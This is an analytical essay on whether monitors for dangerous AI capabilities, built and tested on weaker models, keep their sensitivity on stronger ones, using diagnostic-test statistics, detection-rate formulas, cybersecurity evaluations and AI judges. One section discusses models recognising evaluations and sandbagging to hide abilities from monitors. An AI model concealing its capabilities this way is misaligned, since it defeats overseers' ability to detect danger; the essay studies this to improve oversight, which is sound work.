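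The more basic objection is that higher skill may change the kind of evidence, not just its strength. A mediocre attacker might run a noisy scanner against a server and try 40 published exploits in turn. An expert might read the server's source code for an hour, find a flaw, and send one unremarkable request. A monitor that has learned to look for scanners and exploit attempts would flag more in the mediocre attacker's transcript. The simulation above leaves out this possibility because it assumes that extra skill can only raise the score.

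Evidence from medicine partly supports the objection. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, sensitivity depends on the severity of the disease and on patients' other conditions, some of which cause false negatives. A sicker group of patients could therefore be harder to diagnose if more of them had such a condition. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* reports that some researchers have gone further and called the accuracy of diagnostic and screening tests "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors.

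That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because a tester can check part of the premise by ranking the surrogates by capability and seeing whether sensitivity rises with it. If a monitor catches 70% of the weakest third, 85% of the middle third and 95% of the strongest, there is some reason to expect a high catch rate on models slightly more capable than those tested. The trend is much weaker evidence about far more capable models, and it can be misleading even just above the tested range if the stronger models start to work differently.

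### An example with familiar and new methods

A hypothetical monitor catches 95% of a model's attacks when they use familiar methods and 30% when they use new ones. Most surrogates rely on familiar methods because they lack the skill to devise many of their own. Targets devise new ones more often.

| | Familiar methods | New methods | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share caught | 95% | 30% | |
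| Mix among surrogates | 90% | 10% | 88.5% |
| Mix among targets | 40% | 60% | 56% |

The surrogate figure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, and the target figure is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.56. The monitor catches each kind of case at the same rate in both, so the transfer gap of 32.5 percentage points comes entirely from the different mix of cases.

The conservative reading can be correct for each kind of case and wrong overall. Suppose that greater skill makes every case easier to catch, so that the monitor detects 99% of targets using familiar methods and 40% of those using new ones. If 40% of targets use familiar methods and 60% use new ones, its sensitivity on targets is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.40, or about 64%, far below the 88.5% measured on surrogates. The tester therefore needs a separate hit rate for each kind of case, and the overall rate can hide how little is known about the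 kind that is rarer among surrogates.

With 200 surrogates in the proportions above, only 20 would use new methods, and the monitor would catch six of them. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 20 is about 12% to 54%. Even if the tester knew the mix among targets and the hit rate on familiar methods exactly, that interval would still leave the sensitivity on targets between 45% and 71%.

A better design deliberately includes more of the rare cases. If the tester finds 100 surrogates that use new methods and the monitor catches 30, the interval for that group narrows to between 21% and 40%, and the forecast for targets narrows to between 51% and 62%. This fits Irwig and colleagues' advice in the abstract of their 2002 article that the more a study's population varies, the more we can learn from it about how a test will perform in other settings.

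The tester still has to guess the mix among targets. Without an estimate, the tester can say only that sensitivity lies between 30% and 95%. Even that range assumes that the targets' new methods are like the surrogates'. A target may use methods that are new to the monitor and that no surrogate could have found. If half of the targets' new methods were of this kind and the monitor caught none of them, its sensitivity would be 0.38 + 0.09 = 0.47.

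### Detection beyond the threshold

Capability keeps growing after a model crosses a threshold, which gives a monitor more chances to notice that it has done so. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han calculate how those chances add up. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger, with the threshold at *y*\* and the system's true level, which evaluators cannot see, at *y*ₜ. The function *r*(*u*) gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at level *u*. This rate is per unit of the scale, so it can exceed 1.

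To see where their formula comes from, divide the distance from *y*\* to *y*ₜ into many small steps of width d*u*. The tests aimed at one step detect the system with probability *r*(*u*)d*u* and miss it with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)d*u*, which for a small step is very nearly exp(−*r*(*u*)d*u*). The evaluators overlook the crossing only if the tests miss at every step. Multiplying the exponentials adds up their exponents, so the chance of detecting that the system has passed *y*\* is

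1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If a system is 0.5 units past the threshold, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, when the constant *r* is 2, and 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%, when *r* is 0.2. For evaluators to have a 95% chance of noticing, the system must be 3.0/*r* units past the threshold, which is 1.5 units when *r* is 2 and 15 units when *r* is 0.2. The scale in the paper's illustrations has only ten units, with the threshold at 5, so the tests would never become that reliable when *r* is 0.2.

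Weaker surrogates lie below *y*\*, but the integral covers only levels above it. A tester who measures a rate of 2 on surrogates and puts it into the formula is assuming that *r* stays the same across the threshold. If *r* drops to 0.2 above the threshold, the correct figure is 10%, not the predicted 63%.

The formula also explains the earlier figures of about 0.1 and 0.4 for the chance of never noticing a crossing when *r* falls to 0.1. The drop comes at level 6, one unit past the threshold, and starting rates of 2 and 0.5 fit the published results. By level 10, the chance of a miss is exp(−2 − 0.4) for the higher rate and exp(−0.5 − 0.4) for the lower. Most of the detection happens between the threshold and the drop. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold beyond the drop, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80% in both cases. A developer who designs and tunes a monitor entirely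 on weaker models risks being in this position, where detection gets worse before models reach the threshold.

The formula depends on strong assumptions, which Bova and colleagues say are unlikely to hold in practice. One is that evaluators can rank all dangers on a single scale. A model that is poor at familiar attacks but very good at inventing new ones has no obvious place on such a scale, and a rate measured at "level 4" on familiar attacks is weak evidence of the rate for new attacks of the same severity. Separate scales for separate skills would help, but evaluators would then need to estimate *r* for each.

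The formula also assumes that there are no false positives. A system's estimated danger is the highest level at which any test detects it, so one false detection is enough to make the estimate too high. If a system below the threshold faces 20 independent tests aimed above that threshold, each with a 2% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. A developer could reduce such errors by requiring two detections before acting, but the real sensitivity would then be lower than the formula gives.

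Like the safety-buffer calculation, the formula treats repeated misses as independent, so it is too optimistic for a monitor with a persistent blind spot. At a rate of 2, the formula gives a 37% chance of a miss after half a unit and 14% after a full unit, but with such a blind spot the chance could stay near 37%.

### Premise 4: targets do not conceal their ability more than the surrogates did

A surrogate is labeled positive because it succeeded at a task, so it was not concealing that ability at the time. A model that consistently hid the ability would never get the label and would be missing from the test. The labeling therefore selects for surrogates that show their ability. If even a few targets conceal theirs, the premise that targets resemble the surrogates in this respect is false.

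Bova and colleagues discuss two ways detection could become harder at higher levels of danger. A system that recognises an evaluation may sandbag, because appearing dangerous would make it harder to achieve its goals. Developers may also cause the problem, without any intent on the system's part, by suppressing behaviour that looks dangerous. This makes them more likely to end up with models that have similar capabilities but show them less. Surrogates that predate a monitor have not been through this selection, but the targets may have been.

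Concealment can also make a more dangerous system less likely to be caught. In Bova and colleagues' formula, *r* depends on the level of danger a test targets, not on the system being tested, so a more dangerous system always has at least as high a chance of being caught as a less dangerous one. Now suppose that a system learns to hide its ability from every test once it is one unit past the threshold, and that this cuts *r* from 2 to 0.5 at all levels. The chance of detecting it is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, while a system that hides nothing and is only half a unit past the threshold has a 63% chance of being detected. Bova and colleagues recognise this kind of pattern, suggesting that a skill such as deception may become easier to detect as a system learns to use it in more settings, and then harder again if the system uses it during evaluations.

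Concealing an ability requires more than general skill. The model has to recognise the test, have some motive to do badly, and keep the ability from showing in the evidence the monitor uses. A developer can make this harder by using records of ordinary work, where success is useful to the model, and evidence the model may find harder to control, such as its internal activations. A developer can also keep one monitor out of training, so that training does not select for models that evade it.

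Testing on instructed sandbagging like METR's would not restore the premise, so narrowing the claim seems better. A result on natural surrogates can support the claim that the monitor would flag a target that works openly. The developer then needs separate evidence that the target works openly.

If a share *c* of targets conceal their ability and the monitor catches none of those, its sensitivity is its detection rate on the other targets multiplied by 1 − *c*. With a rate of 90% and a fifth of targets concealing, that gives 72%. But this average may not apply to the first few dangerous models. If they come from one company and one training method, they may all conceal their ability or none may, and the monitor would then catch either almost none of them or about 90%.

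### Premise 5: the negatives resemble those met in use

The spectrum effect applies to negatives as well. Kohn and colleagues warn against using the "wellest of the well" as healthy controls. They discuss a blood test for heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Among the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a long-standing weakness of the heart and tended to score higher than the rest. The test's false-alarm rate was 24% with these 72 included and would have been about 18% without them, but emergency doctors cannot exclude such patients.

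Unrealistic cases and unrealistic controls often occur together. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* cites a review that found the largest overestimates of accuracy in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. The review measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. These studies overestimated this ratio by a factor of 4.9, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain.

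An invented example from Usher-Smith and colleagues shows how this affects a doctor who has to act on a test result. The doctor reads a study that compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that a test for bacterial infection had a sensitivity of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. In a study of the general population, the same test had a sensitivity of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the clinic study, but only 50% based on the general-population study.

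For a capability monitor, small or old models are like the orthopaedic patients, because they are easy to tell apart from a dangerous model. In use, the monitor will mostly have to judge strong models that may be just short of the threshold. Easy negatives also inflate sensitivity, because testers often set the cutoff by the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. Suppose the positives have a capability of 6 on the scale used earlier, with a standard error of 1, and the tester allows 5% false alarms. With negatives at 3, the tester can set the cutoff at about 4.6, and the monitor catches 91% of the positives. If the negatives are at 4.5 instead, the cutoff has to rise to about 6.1, and the monitor catches 44% of the same positives.

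Nobody knows exactly which models the monitor will have to assess, but models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are already good approximations. Sol counts as a positive for finding vulnerabilities and a negative for carrying out the full attack. A tester can use it to measure the sensitivity of an early alarm, then raise the cutoff to the target level and check that the monitor no longer flags it. The negative label is less certain because it depends on Sol having failed at the full attack.

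### When a poor result is enough to reject a monitor

Even a biased study can be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Kohn and colleagues give the example of plain x-rays as a test for faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The surgeons had used the x-rays to make the diagnoses that served as the standard, which would have made the x-rays look more sensitive than they were. The measured sensitivity was still too low, so Kohn and colleagues conclude that a normal x-ray cannot rule out a fault.

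A poor result on surrogates justifies rejecting a monitor only if targets are at least as hard to catch as surrogates. In that case, a monitor with 30% sensitivity on surrogates catches at most 30% of targets, which is not good enough. But 90% would also be only an upper limit and would not guarantee any minimum sensitivity on targets. If the conservative reading is right and targets are easier to catch, a monitor that scores 90% on surrogates catches at least 90% of targets, but one that scores 30% might still catch most of them. A developer who accepts some monitors for their good results and rejects others for their poor ones is therefore assuming that the transfer gap is close to zero.

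Whether surrogates understate or overstate the monitor's performance on the target may also depend on the kind of case. With familiar methods, a more skilled target may leave more of the evidence that the monitor already recognises, so a good result on surrogates could be a lower bound. With new methods, the target is likely to depart further from what the monitor has seen than any surrogate did, so a poor result on surrogates that use new methods is a good reason to reject the monitor, whatever its overall score.

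## Weaker levels of the same capability in current models

A tester who wants to use a current model as a positive example, such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding software vulnerabilities, has to choose a lower threshold. This can be a lower tier in a developer's safety framework, partial progress on a long task, or success on the easier items of a graded test. Each of these thresholds captures only some of what makes the target capability dangerous.

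### Lower tiers in a safety framework

OpenAI's framework has a High level below Critical, and Anthropic's has CB-1 below CB-2. The lower level is convenient for testing because developers already publish verdicts on which models have reached it, although a precautionary verdict is a poor label. The lower level also concerns the same broad kind of harm as the higher one.

However, the two levels may involve different skills. In biology, OpenAI's High level covers helping novices make known threats, while Critical covers helping an expert develop a new one or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for each. The four High tests are mostly about troubleshooting laboratory work. In the four Critical tests, the model has to predict experimental results, such as how a small change to a protein affects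 its function. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, Astra exceeded the cutoff on three of the High tests but reached it on none of the Critical ones. A monitor could therefore be good at recognising troubleshooting skill and still fail to recognise design skill.

Anthropic likewise lists separate evaluations for CB-1 and CB-2 in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The two levels also involve different users. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harm as feasible once a person has enough money, expertise and equipment, and AI can supply some of what they lack. At CB-1, the user has few of these resources and the harm is a known weapon. At CB-2, the harm is more difficult to achieve, and the missing resources are the skills of scarce experts. A transcript of a model teaching a beginner may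 therefore have little in common with one of a model working with a specialist on an unsolved problem.

OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity tiers have more in common, since they involve much of the same work. OpenAI found that Sol, a High model, could produce pieces of exploits. A Critical model also has to join such pieces into a complete attack on hardened targets, without human help. But two tiers have only one gap between them, so a tester needs more levels to learn whether a monitor's sensitivity rises or falls with capability.

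### Partial progress on a long task

A long task can supply more levels, because a model may complete only part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, an older range than the one GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. The work includes stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering.

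A model that reaches the fifth milestone is a positive example for "can reach the fifth milestone". Its transcript has the same setting, tools and style of work as a complete attack, but lacks the later steps. Those steps may need other skills, and a model can get stuck before it has a chance to show them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an example from a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

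Testers can avoid this problem by starting the model from a prepared state at each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) shows what such tests imply about completing the whole task, which depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent has 20 attempts in all, each with a 10% chance of passing the current milestone. If the agent keeps its progress when it fails, it needs at least four successes in total, which has a probability of 13%. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.15%.

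The difference is just as large when the agent never succeeds. Suppose it fails ten times at each of the four milestones. Under the paper's assumptions, the tester can then be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. This bound holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A real intruder is probably closer to the second case, since a failed step does not usually remove the access already gained unless it alerts the defenders.

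These calculations assume that the agent does no better in a real attack than from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption. Prepared states may also deprive monitors of evidence they would have in a complete attack. For example, if the tester supplies stolen credentials at the start of a run, the transcript does not show how the model would have obtained them.

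### Easier items on a graded test

A graded test contains items of different difficulty. In AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these challenges into four tiers, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

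Item response theory provides a finer scale by using right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of every item and the ability of every model together. In a common version, a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *a* describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. All the models are then on a single scale, which the tester can divide into as many levels as they want.

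Short items have the drawback of testing skills in isolation, so success on them may be a poor guide to the rest of the path to harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in chemistry and biology. It measured 12 commercial models' hazardous knowledge, their resistance to attempts to draw out harmful help, and the usability of any help they gave. Correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, even a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.86, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent. A tester who ranks models by knowledge can't assume that the same ranking holds for practical help.

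Refusals and memorised answers can also lead to a wrong estimate of a model's level. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a cutoff of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a browser flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, but then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to break in. Its success was better evidence of memory than of the skill the task was designed to test.

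### Moving the threshold up

When several levels are available, a tester can recreate the developer's position by building a monitor without using any case above a certain level. The tester then runs the monitor on stronger cases whose labels are already known. The procedure has five steps.

1. Order the cases by level, using results that the monitor does not read. Give every model the same testing budget. AISI found that progress on The Last Ones was still improving at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a weak model with a large budget could outrank a stronger one with a small budget.
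2. Choose one level as a pretend threshold. Use only cases below it to write the monitor's instructions, pick its examples and set its cutoff, for instance so that it flags at most 5% of those cases.
3. Freeze the monitor, including the version of any AI model inside it. Run it on the cases at and above the pretend threshold, and record the share that it flags at each level.
4. Move the pretend threshold up one level, rebuild the monitor with the newly available cases, and repeat.
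5. Plot sensitivity against distance, which is the number of levels between a case and the strongest cases that went into the monitor.

With six levels, the tester can build five monitors, the first on level 1 alone and the last on levels 1 to 5. These give five results at a distance of one level but only one at a distance of five. If the target is far away, the developer has the least data at the distances that matter most. The five monitors' results are also not independent, since all five are tested on the level 6 cases.

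Freezing the monitor is difficult. A tester who has read transcripts from the strongest models may write instructions that suit them, even without including any as examples. If the monitor uses a recent AI model, that model may have learned about newer attacks during training. In both cases, the measured sensitivity would be higher than the sensitivity on an unfamiliar model. It is safer if someone who has not seen the stronger cases builds the monitor, using an AI model that predates them. Using successive generations of models as the levels makes this easier.

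### How the choice of curve decides the forecast

Suppose the target lies five levels above the cases used to build the monitor. The tester has 20 positives at each of the first three of those levels and none at the fourth or fifth. The monitor catches 19, 18 and 16, so its sensitivity is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. To forecast its sensitivity on the target, the tester has to fit a curve to these three points and extend it to the fifth level.

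A constant fit uses the overall rate, 53/60, at every distance. In a linear fit, sensitivity falls by the same amount at each level, and the best line is 1.033 − 0.075*d*, where *d* is the distance. In a logistic fit, the log-odds of a catch fall by the same amount at each level, and the best curve is 1/(1 + exp(−(3.75 − 0.786*d*))).

| Levels above | Observed | Constant fit | Linear fit | Logistic fit |
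|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4 | no cases | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 5 | no cases | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The monitor would miss about one dangerous model in eight under the constant fit and more than half under the logistic fit. The linear and logistic curves both pass close to all three observed points, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either. The data don't rule out the constant fit either, since a standard test for a trend gives a p-value of about 0.14.

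More cases would help, but the tester would need many. At a distance of four levels, the linear forecast is 0.73 and the logistic forecast is 0.65. To have an 80% chance of telling these apart with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 170 positives at that distance. Even if the tester knew that sensitivity followed a logistic curve, the 95% confidence interval for the target would still run from about 4% to 94%. With 200 positives at each of the three levels and the same catch rates, the interval would narrow to between 25% and 68%.

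The forecast also treats the levels as evenly spaced. The levels are only ranked, so the step from the fourth to the fifth may differ in size from the step from the first to the second. If the target is as far away as a seventh level would be, the linear forecast drops to 0.51 and the logistic forecast to 0.15. All three curves are also smooth, so none of them allows for a sudden switch to methods that the monitor does not recognise.

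The observed results are more useful as a warning than for forecasting. A fall in sensitivity suggests that stronger models leave a different kind of evidence, and the tester can read the six missed transcripts from the second and third levels to see how it differs.

The tester can also shorten the distance by rebuilding the monitor each time a stronger model appears. If the target is then only one level away, the relevant result is 19 catches out of 20, which gives a 95% lower bound of 0.78 on the catch rate. This is much better than forecasting across five levels, but it depends on models advancing one level at a time.

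### How quickly the levels rose in cybersecurity

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The three complete attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. Any one of those seven transcripts would have given a monitor little evidence that the model could take over the whole network.

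If a model's attacks succeed in 30% of runs, five independent runs will include at least one complete attack 83% of the time. A monitor should therefore read several runs from each model, and the tester should calculate sensitivity per model rather than per transcript.

Completing The Last Ones falls well short of Critical. The range has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. A monitor built on these runs would be based on few attempts to hide, because a model gains nothing by hiding. But stealth is likely to matter against a defended target, and it may develop later than other skills. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on short challenges, the model succeeded on average 100% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but 52% of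 the time at evasion.

The pace of improvement was also hard to predict. AISI tracks how long a cybersecurity task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better still on The Last Ones.

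AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This kind of check shows that a curve fits the existing data well, but it cannot show that the next model will be on the curve. AISI called its exponential fit an imperfect model and not a prediction, and did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

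AISI also could not measure the size of the jump precisely. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight token limit, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task the model could have handled. A tester who expected each new model to be one level above the last would have been wrong about the size of the jump and had no tasks long enough to correct the estimate. In the invented example, if the next model is three levels up instead of one, the monitor's sensitivity is 0.80 instead of 0.95.

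### What supported the verdict on Astra

OpenAI deployed its first model at the High level in cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. The main evidence came from attacks on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised these tests for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the task.

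Astra produced its first working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Either Irregular and OpenAI tested different targets or they defined "hardened" differently.

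Tests for the High level gave some warning, but they could not show how close Critical was. MindFort's *How good is GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's results, reports that Sol scored 96.7% on the hardest set of internal capture-the-flag challenges. On VulnLMP, the test for Critical, Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. With one score almost at its maximum and the other at zero, neither test could measure further progress towards Critical until a model reached that level. OpenAI had retired both tests by the time it published Astra's results.

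A rule that flagged any model scoring above 95% on capture-the-flag challenges as near Critical would have flagged Sol in July, a month before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. That would have been a useful early warning, but the rule could not have distinguished Sol from a model that had reached Critical.

Tests are better for ranking the two models when both score well above zero and well below the maximum. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5% on OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws. On Sandbox Bench, where models attack software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. But OpenAI introduced both tests with Astra, so nobody had Sol's scores as a warning in July.

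OpenAI's account of the cybersecurity assessment describes benchmarks and expert-led tests, but no separate capability monitor whose output could be compared with the decision. The Astra card gives a numerical cutoff for each biology test but none for cybersecurity, so testers don't have even a simple written rule to try on earlier models. OpenAI thus gained a plausible target positive without measuring any monitor's sensitivity on it. It could still do so by building a monitor using only records from Sol and older models, freezing it, and running it on Astra. Detecting this one case would prove very little, but a miss would give the developers a specific failure to study.

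### Starting from the hardest test

Luca Righetti objected to moving from easy tests to harder ones in a 2024 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. He was writing about capability tests, not monitors, and his example was a model that might teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. If the model passes a difficult knowledge test, a sceptic can answer that making a weapon also takes practical skill. The company then tests whether the model can correct faulty laboratory procedures. When a later model passes, the sceptic answers that a layperson would not know which questions to ask. Passing a test therefore only leads to a harder one, even though failing it would suggest that the model is safe. Righetti feared that models would match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify a costly step such as a pause.

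Righetti proposed working backwards from a gold-standard test that would settle the matter. In it, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, access to a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. He accepted that a real trial might have to differ a good deal from this for practical or ethical reasons. He mainly wanted people to agree in advance on tests hard and realistic enough to justify action.

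The objection also applies to monitors. A tester who keeps adding easy levels can measure the bottom of the scale well and still learn little about the top. The Astra decision also supports Righetti, because OpenAI had already retired its High-level tests and relied on attacks against a real browser and operating system.

When no model passes a hard test, there are no positives to check the test on. It may be that no model is dangerous, or the test may be unable to detect one that is. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found mid-2025 AI models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. In a different study, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

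Perhaps the models helped with writing but not with laboratory work, or perhaps the trial was too small. If 153 people were split evenly between the two groups, and 5% of the internet group and 15% of the AI group finished, the trial would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

This reply applies mainly to failures, since Astra's exploits needed no positive control to show that they worked. People could serve as the control for some hard tests. For example, Righetti's trial could include a third group with an experienced human mentor. If that group also failed, the trial would be too short or too difficult to detect a useful mentor, and the AI group's failure would be little evidence that the AI couldn't help.

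Hard tests also take too much work to replace monitors. The browser test alone took Astra and its subagents 41 hours under expert supervision, and a developer could hardly repeat that for every version of every model. A developer would do better to use the hard test to define the target and label the few models that reach it, and to check the monitor on weaker levels in the meantime. If the monitor's sensitivity falls as the levels rise, the developer should run the hard test sooner, regardless of which curve best fits the results.

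## Transcript-reading judges tested on later models

A developer can test how well a monitor works on unfamiliar models by building it from older models, freezing it and running it on newer ones. Researchers from LASR Labs, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions came close to this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. They calibrated AI judges on the models of one half-year and had them rate the models of the next. The best method worked well in coding and cybersecurity and less reliably in science and maths. In maths it failed badly on the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

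The researchers wanted to get more use out of tests that have become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found signs that nearly half of the benchmarks it covered had this problem, and keeping the questions private did not prevent it.

### Easy tasks as evidence, hard tasks as the answer key

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, with eight models in nearly every group. In each test, one group served as reference models, whose capability the judge could use for calibration, and the next group served as targets. The main results cover 16 targets, from late 2025 and early 2026. Each group mixed strong and weak models, so a judge could not do well by always guessing high.

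The tasks came from existing benchmarks in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity set had 117 capture-the-flag challenges. A task counted as saturated, or easy, if the three strongest reference models all solved it, and as unsaturated, or hard, if they did not. The judge read transcripts from at most 100 easy tasks, and only where the model had reached the right answer. The hard tasks were used only to measure the capability the judge was trying to predict.

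### A common scale for models and tasks

The answer key comes from item response theory, the same method that places the models and items of a graded test on one scale. The study added a floor for lucky guesses, so a model of ability θ solves a task with probability

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

As before, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The new term, *c*, is the chance of guessing right. It is 0.25 for a question with four options and 0 for an open question. On an open task with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, a model at θ = 0 succeeds 27% of the time, a model at 1 succeeds 50% of the time, and a model at 2 succeeds 73% of the time. If *a* is 2 and *b* stays at 1, the figures are 12%, 50% and 88%.

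The researchers fitted the formula to all the models' answers. They then held the task parameters fixed and re-estimated each model's θ from the hard tasks alone, which put models from different half-years on one scale. A developer rating a model on its release day would have a rougher scale, because it would not yet have later models' answers to help estimate the tasks' difficulty.

The same formula can measure other traits, because the meaning of θ depends entirely on the tasks and how the tester scores them. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), θ is a model's tendency to respond safely.

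Small samples also make the scale uncertain. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that estimation methods suited to large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a fit to answers from 192 models, but the half-year groups include only 23 models with cybersecurity results, and the 95% intervals for their overall ability mostly extend 0.3 to 0.4 units either way.

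### Four ways to turn transcripts into a prediction

The baseline assigns every target the average ability of the reference models, without reading any transcripts. A developer could infer no more than that from a test that every model passes. The paper compares the baseline with four methods, which it calls protocols.

One measures simple features of the transcript, such as its length, the number of tool calls, and how often the model hedges or corrects itself. Another converts each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Both use a regression on the reference models to turn these measurements into a value of θ. In absolute scoring, a language model reads one transcript at a time and rates the capability of the model that produced it from 1 to 10. A straight line fitted to the reference models then converts the average rating into θ.

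In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct transcripts of the same task and labels one as coming from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever transcript comes first. The researchers chose the judge from the three strongest reference models, so it was always older than its targets.

The win counts become a prediction in three steps.

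1. Suppose the judge prefers the target to a certain reference model in 30 of 40 comparisons. The log-odds of a win, with one added to each count to avoid infinities, are ln(31/11) = 1.04.
2. Comparisons between pairs of reference models show how a known difference in ability affects the log-odds. Suppose that one unit of θ adds 0.8. The target is then 1.04/0.8 = 1.3 units above this reference model.
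3. A weighted average combines such estimates across reference models and benchmarks. It also includes the average ability of the reference models as a starting guess, which counts for more when the comparisons are uninformative.

The method drops any benchmark on which a judge can't tell the reference models apart, and if no usable comparisons remain, it predicts the baseline. This is the wrong default for a monitor, because a new model that the judge can't assess gets the rating of an average older one.

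### Results on the newest models

The researchers scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted and measured θ. Averaged over the 16 targets and four subjects, this error was 0.26 for pairwise judging and 1.37 for the baseline. In units of θ, the typical misses were about 0.5 and 1.2, respectively.

| Mean squared error | Science | Maths | Coding | Cybersecurity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
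| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Simple features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

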